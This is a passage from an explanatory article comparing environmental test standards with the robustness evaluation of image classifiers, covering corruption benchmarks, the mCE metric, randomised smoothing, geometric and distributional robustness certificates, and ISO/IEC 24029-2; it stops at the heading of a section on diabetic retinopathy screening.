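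Aldridge also examined long tests that repeat the worst-case day from military standards. Each day in the test may be realistic, but Aldridge estimated the chance of such a sequence in nature at about one in a million.

Metal fatigue has its own formula, *Miner's rule*. Suppose a bracket would break after N₁ cycles of weak vibration or N₂ cycles of strong vibration. If it undergoes n₁ of the first and n₂ of the second, the rule predicts that it will break when

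> n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ = 1

Under Miner's rule, a bracket that can take a million weak cycles or 100,000 strong ones would break after 500,000 weak and 50,000 strong. Engineers derive the 7.5th-power rule for shorter vibration tests from Miner's rule, using data on how quickly the number of cycles to failure falls as vibration gets stronger. Miner's rule gives only a rough estimate because it ignores the order of the cycles, which can matter in practice.

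These formulas turn an exaggerated test into evidence about ordinary use. Without such a formula, an image classifier's score in fog thicker than any real fog shows only how well it classifies images in that fog.

### Where more stress is not simply worse

Some of the people Hamilton and Plotkin interviewed urged caution with accelerated tests, because results do not always change in proportion to the stress. A more extreme condition sometimes does less harm than a milder one.

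*Resonance* is the best-known exception. Every part has natural frequencies at which it vibrates most strongly. A circuit board might amplify motion twentyfold at its natural frequency of 120 hertz but increase it by only a third at 60 hertz. Shaking that board at 2 g (twice the acceleration of gravity) at 120 hertz would then bend it about three times as far as shaking it at 10 g at 60 hertz. More force at the same frequency is usually worse, but a higher frequency may be better or worse. Random vibration solves much of this problem by covering a band of frequencies at once, and engineers can also sweep slowly through the band beforehand to find the resonances.

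Similarly, electricity jumps most easily between two conductors at a certain low air pressure, which depends on the distance between them. High-voltage equipment on a rocket may work on the launch pad and in the vacuum of space but arc on the way up. Testing only at the two ends of the pressure range would miss this failure.

Raising the temperature can also remove a hazard. The fungus test in revision C ran for 28 days at 30 °C, which suits mould. At 71 °C most of the mould would die, and the equipment would look safer than it is.

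## ImageNet-C: standard corruptions for image classifiers

ImageNet-C is machine learning's nearest equivalent to a test chamber. It is a collection of photographs that software has fogged, blurred or otherwise degraded in standard ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 *corruptions* to the 50,000 validation photographs from ImageNet, a dataset of pictures in 1,000 categories. One aim was to stop researchers from picking corruptions that suited their own models.

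| Group | Corruptions | Typical causes |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the graininess of light itself, errors in stored bits |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, textured windows, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Snowfall, ice on the lens, fog, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting, enlarging a small image, file compression |

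Each of the 15 corruptions comes in five severities, so every photograph has 75 degraded versions. The software adds some natural variation, for example by drawing a different fog cloud for each photograph.

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to measure how classifiers handle unfamiliar corruptions, as people handle a new photo filter. They therefore discourage developers from training on the 15 corruptions and expect anyone who does to disclose it. They allow training on other distortions.

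### Mean corruption error

Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, tends to hide an object more than a change in brightness does. To put them on a similar footing, Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012. The *corruption error* (CE) for corruption c is

> CE(c) = [E(c,1) + E(c,2) + … + E(c,5)] / [A(c,1) + A(c,2) + … + A(c,5)]

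where E(c,s) is the classifier's error rate under corruption c at severity s, and A(c,s) is AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the 15 CEs. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and lower is better.

Here is a small example with two corruptions and invented error rates, in percent.

| | Clean images | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
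| New classifier, fog | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 225 |
| AlexNet, fog | 45 | 55 | 65 | 75 | 85 | 95 | 375 |
| New classifier, pixelation | 25 | 40 | 45 | 60 | 75 | 80 | 300 |
| AlexNet, pixelation | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 300 |

The new classifier's CE is 225/375 = 60% for fog and 300/300 = 100% for pixelation, so its mCE is 80%. Some of this improvement over AlexNet comes from making fewer errors on clean images. *Relative* corruption error removes this advantage by subtracting each classifier's clean error rate at each severity. It is (225 − 125)/(375 − 225) = 67% for fog and (300 − 125)/(300 − 225) = 233% for pixelation. The mean is 150%, so the new classifier loses more accuracy than AlexNet when images are corrupted.

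Hendrycks and Dietterich found something similar in real classifiers. ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%. By the relative measure, however, robustness had not improved from AlexNet to ResNet-50 and had possibly declined.

The average also hides differences between corruptions. ResNet-18 had a better mCE than VGG-19 (84.7% against 88.9%), but VGG-19 was slightly better in fog (75% against 78%) and much worse on pixelated images (102% against 80%). Someone buying a classifier for a foggy harbour with a high-resolution camera might therefore do better with VGG-19. Tailoring under MIL-STD-810 would have removed pixelation from that buyer's test plan.

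Like most public benchmarks, ImageNet-C has no pass mark. Choosing one would be hard, because an mCE of 60% means only that a classifier makes roughly 60% as many errors as AlexNet. A buyer needs to know the error rate in the conditions the classifier will meet.

### Severity without a unit

A temperature of 49 °C is the same in a test chamber as in a desert, but fog at severity 3 is a setting in the software that draws the fog. ImageNet-C does not tie that setting to a visibility in metres.

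Lohn tested networks on photographs degraded at ten strengths, but the same strength means something different for each degradation because of how he chose the ranges. He set most of them by eye, from slight but noticeable to a level that would hinder a person's recognition without preventing it. The strongest blur had a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and the largest patch was a square 150 pixels wide. He used a narrower range for two kinds of noise because the networks handled them much worse than people do.

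Even the shape of an accuracy curve can depend on the scale used for corruption strength. Lohn increased the width of the patch in equal steps, so at half the maximum strength the patch covered only a quarter of the maximum area. Accuracy fell slowly at first and then faster, as one would expect if it depends on the area covered. But area is not the only factor, because all five networks lost more accuracy when Lohn covered about the same area with many small patches. That decline was steady at first and then levelled off.

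VGG-16 and VGG-19 were comparatively stable when Lohn changed the brightness, while Inception and Xception were comparatively stable under noise. Blur reduced accuracy to a plateau well above random guessing, but most other degradations kept lowering it. These differences are a problem for Lohn's proposal to set failure rates by distance from the training data, since no single distance would suit every degradation and network.

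### Corruptions outside the list

*On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (Mintun, Kirillov and Xie, 2021) tests whether a classifier that does well on all 15 corruptions also copes with others. The paper focuses on *data augmentation*, in which developers add altered copies of images to the training data. Developers usually leave out alterations that appear in the test, but the ones they use may look much the same. For example, overlaying several shifted copies of a picture produces something like motion blur.

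Mintun and colleagues measured this resemblance by feeding altered images to a neural network and comparing its internal responses. They then trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, using 512 combinations of nine simple alterations. For 12 of 15 corruptions, error was clearly lower when at least some of the training alterations resembled the corruption. A corruption's name did not reliably indicate what it resembled. Frosted-glass blur, for example, behaved more like noise than like blur, probably because it shuffles pixels at random.

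Next, they built 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a ResNet-50 with ordinary training would make about as many errors on the new set as on ImageNet-C. The other rows show the same network trained with different augmentation methods.

| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement over ordinary training, old → new |
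|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 → 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 → 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 → 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 → 9.4 points |

AugMix and Patch Gaussian, which adds squares of noise to training images, were practically tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, Patch Gaussian lost nearly all of its advantage, while AugMix kept more than half. Mintun and colleagues also tested five models that did not rely mainly on augmentation. These models' error rates changed by −3.4 to +1.1 points, so the new set was not simply harder.

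Without two of the new set's ten corruptions, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian would have performed almost the same as ordinary training. Mintun and colleagues recommend treating corruptions like any other data and holding some back for a final test. Otherwise, developers may tune their models to the listed corruptions.

If a classifier will work in fog, its developers should train it on fog, even though fog is one of the listed corruptions. A good score in realistic fog is then useful evidence of how the classifier will perform in fog, but a buyer should not take it as evidence about smoke or a scratched lens.

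### Simulated and natural shifts

All of these corruptions are artificial. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) examined whether models that are robust to artificial changes are also robust to differences between real photographs. It evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. One was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs that researchers collected by repeating the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. People do about equally well on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2.

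More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so Taori and colleagues separated robustness from general accuracy. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the old ones. A model's *effective robustness* is how far it lies above that curve:

> ρ = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on old photographs)

Suppose standard models that score 80% on the old photographs usually score 68% on the new ones. A model that scores 80% on the old photographs and 71% on the new ones has an effective robustness of 3 points.

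Among the nonstandard models, effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. Models trained on much more data were the main exception to the general lack of progress, but their gains were small. At best, extra data reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one model trained on 300 million images showed no gain.

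The low correlation is good evidence against using mCE as a measure of general robustness, which Hendrycks and Dietterich had hoped researchers could do. It is weaker evidence about any particular corruption, because the photographs in ImageNetV2 are not especially foggy or blurred. It does not show, for example, that simulated fog is a poor guide to real fog.

Training on some artificial alterations did help with other shifts. A model trained with DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Mintun and colleagues suggest that training on artificial changes helps with real ones when the two look alike. If they are right, a certifier would have to compare simulated fog with photographs of real fog before relying on the simulation.

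### Accuracy on the line

Taori's results can also be read more optimistically. If accuracy on the original test set predicts accuracy under shift so well, perhaps certifiers can predict performance in new conditions without a special robustness test. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) explored this idea in *Accuracy on the Line* by plotting the accuracy of more than 3,000 trained models on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data. After they rescaled both axes, the points often fell close to a straight line.

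| Shift | R² of the line | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a newly collected version, CIFAR-10.2 | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images to later years, worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| CIFAR-10 to simulated fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| CIFAR-10 to simulated brightness changes | 0.940 | 519 |

An R² of 1 would mean that every point lies exactly on the line. Miller and colleagues describe a simple case in which such a line appears. Imagine two categories as two clouds of points. A shift changes the distance between their centres by a factor α and their spread by a factor γ, and may also move them in a random direction. For linear classifiers with many input dimensions,

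> Φ⁻¹(accuracy after the shift) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before it)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If α is 0.7 and γ is 1, a classifier with 97.7% accuracy (2 standard deviations) falls to 91.9% (1.4), still more accurate than one that falls from 84.1% (1) to 75.8% (0.7).

The derivation assumes the clouds are equally wide in every direction. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. Adding equal noise in all directions changes the shape of the clouds, and for Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 the R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images, the R² rose to 0.93.

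Medical images were a more worrying exception. Miller and colleagues trained classifiers to find tumours in tissue slides from several hospitals, then tested them on slides from another hospital that stained and imaged its slides differently. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the familiar hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. More varied training images narrowed this range but did not eliminate it.

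*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can make the models that do best on familiar data do worst after the data shifts.

The line is also of limited use as evidence for a certificate because its slope differs from one shift to another. Someone has to test several models in a new condition before using the line to predict the next model's result. Such predictions could save work for a laboratory that tests many similar classifiers in the same kind of fog.

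### Models trained on the web

The main experiments so far date from 2019 to 2021, and most of the models in them were trained only on ImageNet or smaller datasets. Developers now train vision models on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, many of which are already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C therefore no longer tests such models on unfamiliar inputs. They easily found pictures resembling its corruptions in a large public collection of web images.

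Their replacement has six deliberately strange distortions, each at five strengths. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, one covers it with small "stickers" cut from other photographs, and one lightens and darkens it in a checkerboard pattern. Li and colleagues tested 58 models, and 19 people in a darkened laboratory, on sorting pictures into 16 categories. The figures below are percentages correct, averaged over the five strengths.

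| | Checkerboard | Mosaic | Stickers | All six distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a large vision model | 97.2 | 48.8 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| ViT-L, pre-trained by OpenAI | 98.6 | 52.6 | 22.4 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4o | 80.1 | 42.8 | 36.5 | 54.1 |
| Best human | 63.4 | 58.0 | 35.7 | 55.2 |

The best models now match or beat people overall, a clear change from earlier studies. But a buyer who saw only the checkerboard and mosaic results would choose ViT-L over EVA-G, and get a model with less than half of EVA-G's accuracy on stickers. Rankings also differed between LAION-C and ImageNet-C. Across 40 models, the rank correlation was 0.66, so the two benchmarks ranked about one in six pairs of models in the opposite order.

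Models can be trained on the new distortions too. When Li and colleagues did this with one large model, its accuracy on stickers rose from 24.6% to 67.4%, so they ask developers not to use LAION-C for training. A test of performance on unfamiliar inputs gets easier once developers can train for it, whereas an environmental laboratory doesn't have to keep its test temperatures secret.

Researchers still use the older benchmarks. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a Meta vision model with up to 7 billion parameters and reports that it was the most robust of the models compared on ImageNet-C. A rival model scored slightly higher on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, two sets of difficult but unaltered photographs. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (November 2026) used corrupted CIFAR-10 images to study DINOv3's internal layers.

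### Comparing severities across corruptions

ImageNet-C grades every corruption from 1 to 5, but a model that withstands severity 5 of one corruption may not withstand severity 1 of another. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) found a similar mismatch in vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. They applied 49 kinds of alteration, most at low, medium and high severity, for 133 settings in total. On a set of general questions, the strongest darkening lowered the average accuracy of nine models by 1.6 percentage points, while the mildest frosted-glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 high-severity corruptions.

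Depending on the model, about 65% to 90% of the mild corruptions lowered scores on these questions by at most one point. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from a few settings that distorted or resampled the image. A certifier who tested a handful of corruptions and averaged the results could easily miss these drops.

Even within one type of corruption, higher severity does not always make the test harder. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes that mild corruption sometimes improves accuracy, and that many benchmark questions get the same answer however badly the image is damaged. Such questions make a model look robust without testing its vision. In Saxena and colleagues' experiments, the small model Qwen3-VL-4B answered 31.5% of a set of specialist questions correctly with clean images and 24.4% without images. Its average score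 was about half a point higher on corrupted images than on clean ones, but even the clean images had helped it only a little.

A pass criterion based only on lost accuracy would favour models that ignore the image or start with a low score. In an extreme case from *BRUCE* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0% on one set of chemistry questions with clean images, so corruption could not lower its score. Requiring a minimum accuracy under each condition would avoid this problem, and comparing scores with and without the images would show whether the test depends on vision.

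Environmental engineers don't compare the severity of different hazards either. A radio that works at 49 °C may still break when someone drops it, so the laboratory tests for both heat and drops. But the engineers have a fairly stable list of physical hazards, and they measure each one in the same unit in the test chamber and in the field. An AI certifier could copy part of this by listing each corruption separately, with its own measured scale and highest acceptable error rate. For fog, the scale could be visibility in metres, checked against real photographs. The certificate would then support a claim about fog, but raindrops on the lens would need a separate entry and test.

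## Mathematical certificates for a stated range of change

A test on ImageNet-C covers five severities of each corruption, and testers have to guess what happens between them. A proof can cover every point in a range. If someone proves that a classifier labels a photograph "car" at every rotation from −5° to +5°, the result holds at 3.217° even if nobody tested that angle. Machine-learning researchers call such a proof a *robustness certificate*. Despite the name, it is not certification, because no authority issues it.

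Researchers developed these proofs in response to *adversarial examples*, images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Developers tested many defences against known attacks, but stronger attacks later broke most of those defences. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out that such a test shows only that a particular attack failed. A radio in the desert faces whatever temperatures occur there, whereas an attacker can search for a change that makes a classifier fail. A proof that no change up to a given size will alter the classifier's answer covers both deliberate and accidental changes within that limit.

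Exact methods either prove that no change in the stated range makes the classifier wrong or find one that does. By 2019 nobody had made them work on networks with more than about 100,000 internal values, and ImageNet classifiers need far more. Conservative methods handle larger networks, but they sometimes fail to find a proof even when the classifier is right everywhere in the range.

### Randomised smoothing

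Cohen and colleagues' method, *randomised smoothing*, works with a classifier of any size because it uses only the classifier's answers. It has four steps.

1. Make many copies of the image and add random Gaussian noise to every pixel value in each copy. The standard deviation of the noise is σ.
2. Run the classifier on all the copies and take the most common answer. This voting procedure is the *smoothed classifier*, and the proof applies to it and not to the original classifier.
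3. Calculate a lower bound, p, on the probability that the classifier gives the winning answer for a noisy copy.
4. Convert p into a radius, R. No change to the image smaller than R can alter the result of the vote.

The size of a change here is its ℓ2 length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel value.

The formula for R is easiest to derive with two classes, such as "cat" and "dog". Suppose the classifier answers "cat" for at least a fraction p of the noisy copies. If someone changes the image by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. How far it can move before "cat" loses its majority depends on where the boundary between cats and dogs lies, and for a large network nobody knows that. Cohen and colleagues therefore assume the worst boundary that is consistent with p, which turns out to be a flat one at right angles to the change. The noise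 in any one direction follows a bell curve, so this boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) away from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ again converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. After the change, the share of votes for "cat" is at least

> Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change. The share stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

> R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

The formula still holds with more than two classes if one assumes all the other votes go to a single rival. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone.

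Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and R is about 1.16.

The certifier has to estimate p from a sample. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each image, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph, and accepted a 0.1% chance of stating too large a radius. The reasoning is the same as for the 299 inputs in the first section. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer, the certifier can conclude only that p is at least 0.99993, which limits R to about 3.8σ.

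### What a pixel radius covers

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, which developers usually scale to run from 0 to 1. If slightly brighter light raises every value by b, the length of the change is b × √150,528, or about 388b. A proof with a radius of 1.16 therefore covers a rise of at most about 0.003. One grey level in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so the proof does not cover even the smallest uniform change in brightness that the file can record.

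Cohen and colleagues note that a radius of 1 allows one colour value in one pixel to go from zero to full strength (255 levels), or a change of 25 levels in each of 100 pixels, or 8 levels in each of 1,000. A comparable certificate for a radio might limit the total energy the radio absorbs, whether that energy comes from a warm afternoon or a spark.

The radius is even smaller relative to the noise in the voting procedure. At σ = 0.5, the noise typically has a length of about 194, about 170 times R, yet the classifier in the example still gets 99% of the noisy copies right. This is possible because random noise almost never points in the most damaging direction, while the guarantee must also hold for changes in that direction.

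### Certified accuracy and ordinary accuracy

*Certified accuracy* at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a proven radius at least that large. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, using a smoothed classifier with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, they certified 12%, and ordinary accuracy was 44%. More noise allows larger radii but obscures more of the image.

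A certified accuracy of 49% supports an envelope claim with a maximum error rate, r, of about 51% for images like those in the test set. Few buyers would accept that error rate. Some researchers instead report the *average certified radius*, which *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) defines as the mean radius over correctly classified images. A few images with very large radii can raise this average, so it is a poor basis for a pass criterion.

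Classifiers and proofs have both improved since 2019. One approach uses a diffusion model, the kind of network that generates pictures, to remove the noise from each copy before it is classified. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) combines such a model with an ImageNet classifier whose ordinary accuracy is 88.6%. The cleaned copies still differ somewhat from real photographs, which is a small covariate shift. Certified accuracy improved significantly when developers made the classifier robust to this shift.

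*Lipschitz networks* limit how fast each class score can change as the image changes, so they need no random noise. If no score can change by more than 1 per unit of distance, and the top score leads by 2, then no change shorter than 1 can alter the answer. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales this design to billions of parameters and reports 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1.

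Proofs of robustness still lag behind test results on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of the field, reports that the best classifier on this dataset keeps 74% accuracy under attack, but this figure was measured in tests and has not been proven. The classifier's developers trained it on 300 million generated images. More data also raises certified accuracy, by about 5% each time the training set doubles.

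*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports much higher figures for CIFAR-10, between 81% and 86% for radii from 0.5 to 3. Those radii are measured in ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes in all pixel values, so they are not comparable with the ℓ2 radii above. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ1 radius of 3 covers a uniform change of about 0.001 per value, or a quarter of a grey level. The method also replaces much of the sampling with a linear approximation of the network, so its results depend on the accuracy of that approximation.

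Certifiers also have to trust the software that does the calculation, just as a laboratory has to trust the calibration of its thermometers in a heat test. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found that earlier programs for Lipschitz-style certificates could declare an answer safe when it was not, and that an attacker could exploit this. Some relied on an approximation that can underestimate how fast a network's output changes. They wrote a replacement and proved that its code is correct.

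### Certificates in degrees and brightness

One way to fix the mismatch of units is to add noise to the condition instead of the pixels. In Li, Rimanic and colleagues' *TSS* (2020), the smoothed classifier returns the most common prediction over copies of the image with randomly altered brightness. Adding brightness twice is the same as adding the total once, so the derivation of R still works, and R is now an amount of brightness. With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.47, nearly half the range from black to white, whereas the pixel-noise certificate covered a brightness change of 0.003.

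Blur works in a similar way, because two Gaussian blurs in a row equal one larger blur. Rotation is harder because a computer has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns an image, so two 15° turns give a slightly different picture from one 30° turn. TSS therefore rotates the image to many closely spaced angles and calculates how much the pixels could change between neighbouring angles. If the pixel-noise radius at each angle is larger than that change, the proof covers all the angles in between.

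DeepG, an earlier method, calculates bounds on each pixel's value instead of randomly sampling the classifier's answers. As the image turns, each pixel value traces a curve, and DeepG encloses the curve between two straight lines. It first fits the lines to a sample of angles, then moves them apart by a safety margin based on the fastest the pixel could change between samples. Another program follows the resulting range of images through the network, layer by layer. The proof succeeds if the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for any other.

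*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) made it much faster to certify networks against geometric changes such as rotation. For rotations of up to 10° in either direction on CIFAR-10, DeepG took about 40 minutes per image on a CPU, while their version, Super-DeepG, took under 8 seconds on a GPU. The researchers, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, eventually want to verify runway detection, but their method so far handles only classification. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (2022) had already verified a driving network against geometric changes.

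| Method | Images | Range of change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise (2019) | ImageNet | ℓ2 length up to 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| TSS | ImageNet | Brightness ±40% | 74.4%* | 70.0% |
| TSS | ImageNet | Blur with a standard deviation of up to 6 pixels | 74.4%* | 51.6% |
| TSS | ImageNet | Rotation ±30° | 74.4%* | 30.4% |
| Super-DeepG | CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 74% | 65% |
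| Super-DeepG | TinyImageNet | Rotation ±5° | 26.0% | 13.0% |

\* Accuracy of an unprotected model with the same architecture.

The brightness result is close to what a buyer would want. Under random brightness changes of up to 40%, the unprotected model's accuracy fell to 19.6%. The smoothed model scored 70.4%, just above the 70.0% that Li, Rimanic and colleagues had proved.

Protection was less useful against changes in size. When attackers enlarged or shrank ImageNet photographs by up to 30%, the unprotected model scored about 50%. The smoothed model scored about 36%, and the proof guaranteed a score of 26.4%. A buyer who needs the best performance would choose the unprotected model, even though it has no proof.

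A low certified accuracy can also result from a weak proof rather than a weak classifier. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues tested one network on handwritten digits, with rotations of up to 30° either way. They certified 86 of 100 images when they split the range into 6° intervals, and 98 when they used 1° intervals, with the same network and range. So a missing certificate may only mean that the proof needs more computing time, whereas a failed heat test shows a fault in the radio being tested.

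### Certificates for whole distributions

Each of these proofs applies to a single image, but a buyer wants to know the error rate on future images. Other researchers have therefore tried to prove that average performance holds for every distribution within a stated distance of the test data.

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average change to the examples in one distribution that would turn it into another. An imagined adversary alters each example to maximize the loss minus a fixed penalty per unit of change. The average of these maximum values, plus the penalty per unit multiplied by the permitted distance, is an upper limit on the average loss for any distribution within that distance. The calculation is practical only if the permitted distance is small and the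 loss changes smoothly with the input, which is not true of many common networks.

Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, remove the need for a smooth network by adding noise to a condition, as TSS does. Their bound is

> accuracy after the shift ≥ accuracy before the shift − erf(ε / (2√2 σ))

The error function, erf, comes from the bell curve. The bound depends on four assumptions:

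- The shift changes the images but not the right answers.
- Each new image is a transformed version of an original one, and the average size of the transformation is at most ε.
- Transformations add up, so that a change of 1 followed by a change of 2 is a change of 3, and a change of 0 leaves the image alone.
- The classifier applies a random transformation to every image before classifying it, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, both before and after the shift.

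The proof compares random versions of an original image with random versions of the shifted image. The two sets overlap, and the classifier's average accuracy can differ between them only because of the part that does not overlap, which the erf term measures. This term rises more and more slowly with distance, so its value at the average distance is at least as large as its average over all the images.

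Suppose a colour shift of 1 doubles the red in a picture relative to the other colours, σ is 0.8, and the classifier's accuracy before the shift is 90%. If the average shift is at most 0.2, the erf term is about 0.10, and accuracy stays above 80%. With an average shift of 0.4, the guarantee falls to about 70%. Kumar and colleagues could calculate such a certificate for CIFAR-10 in about 25 seconds, from 100,000 samples and with 99.9% confidence, whereas Cohen and colleagues had needed 15 seconds for each image.

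However, the limit applies to the average shift. An average of 0.2 could mean that every picture is slightly redder, or that a tenth of them have four times as much red and the rest are unchanged. In the second case, the 80% guarantee would hold even if the classifier got every picture in that tenth wrong.

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, make no assumption about how the images change. They measure the size of the change by the *Hellinger distance*, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Their method needs only the model's error rate on the original data. They applied it to large networks for images and text.

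This generality makes the bound loose. In the first section's example, a flu epidemic raised a symptom checker's error rate from 2.4% to 5.2%. The Hellinger distance between the patients before and during the epidemic is about 0.32. For that distance, Weber and colleagues' formula gives a maximum error rate of about 33%, because the bound must hold for every shift of the same size, including shifts that mostly add cases the checker gets wrong.

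Certifiers must also decide how large a shift to allow for. Weber and colleagues could calculate the Hellinger distance when only the proportions of the answers changed, but they describe estimating it for changes in realistic inputs as largely an open problem. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) requires the user to choose a limit on the Wasserstein distance or estimate one from data with a valid margin for error. Neither distance has a public record to support a limit, as the 49 °C limit does.

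None of this protects against concept shift, a change in the right answers for the same inputs. *Available Guardrails* (2026) examines certificates for systems that answer only when they are confident enough. When this was the only change, the inputs contained no information that could correct the certificate. With 5% of the answers changed, new labelled data restored most of the system's precision, but it answered only about half as many requests. With 10% changed, it stopped answering requests.

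### ISO/IEC 24029-2

Part 2 of the international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (ISO/IEC 24029-2, 2023) sets out how to use formal methods, which are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets a requirement. Developers describe the network and the requirement mathematically, then apply a method that gives a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result.

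The standard's *domain* is similar to an envelope. It must consist of clearly defined attributes, which should have limits. For example, a system that finds faces in pictures needs faces at least 40 pixels wide and high, typically with more than 70% of the face visible. Its performance declines as the camera moves too far above or below the face.

To prove that a network still performs well with noisy inputs, developers must state a *stability property*, such as "the answer stays the same", and the ranges of inputs and outputs over which they checked it. A proof for the training or test images alone does not meet the standard's definition of a stability criterion. Two networks are comparable only if they perform the same task and the developers proved the same property over the same domain. A similar rule would help buyers compare radios sold as "MIL-STD-810 compliant".

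Like MIL-STD-810, the standard lets its users choose the ranges. It also separates *local* properties, which concern one test image and its variations, from *global* ones, which hold for all possible inputs. Global properties are easier to state when each input has a physical meaning. For example, engineers can specify the valid values of each input to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Most proofs about images are local because a single pixel has no such meaning.

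### Fog and new cameras

Every certificate stated in degrees or brightness relies on a formula for how the image changes. TSS models a brighter scene by adding the same amount to every pixel value. In a real camera, more light raises bright areas more than dark ones, until the brightest parts turn plain white. The proof is correct for changes that follow the formula, but someone still has to check the formula against photographs.

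Fog needs a more complicated formula because it replaces more of an object's light with grey the further the object is from the camera. An ordinary photograph doesn't record those distances. Kumar and colleagues leave weather to future work, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that simple equations often cannot describe such changes. It proposes training a second neural network to generate them. For fog, this network would turn clear pictures into foggy ones, with a few numbers controlling the density, and the certifier would prove that the classifier gives the right answer for every setting. The guarantee would then depend on how well the generated fog matches real fog, as a score on simulated corruptions does.

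There may be no formula for the change from an old camera to a new one. The cameras can differ in lens, sensor and the software that sharpens and compresses pictures. Two classifiers with equal scores on the old camera may score differently on the new one. If no permitted transformation turns the old pictures into the new ones, Kumar and colleagues' distance is infinite and their bound guarantees nothing. Weber and colleagues' distance reaches its maximum of 1 if the two sets of pictures do not overlap. A certifier would need to photograph many of the same scenes with both cameras to model the difference accurately, and would then have enough pictures to test the classifier directly.

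## Diabetic retinopathy screening: approval for a named camera

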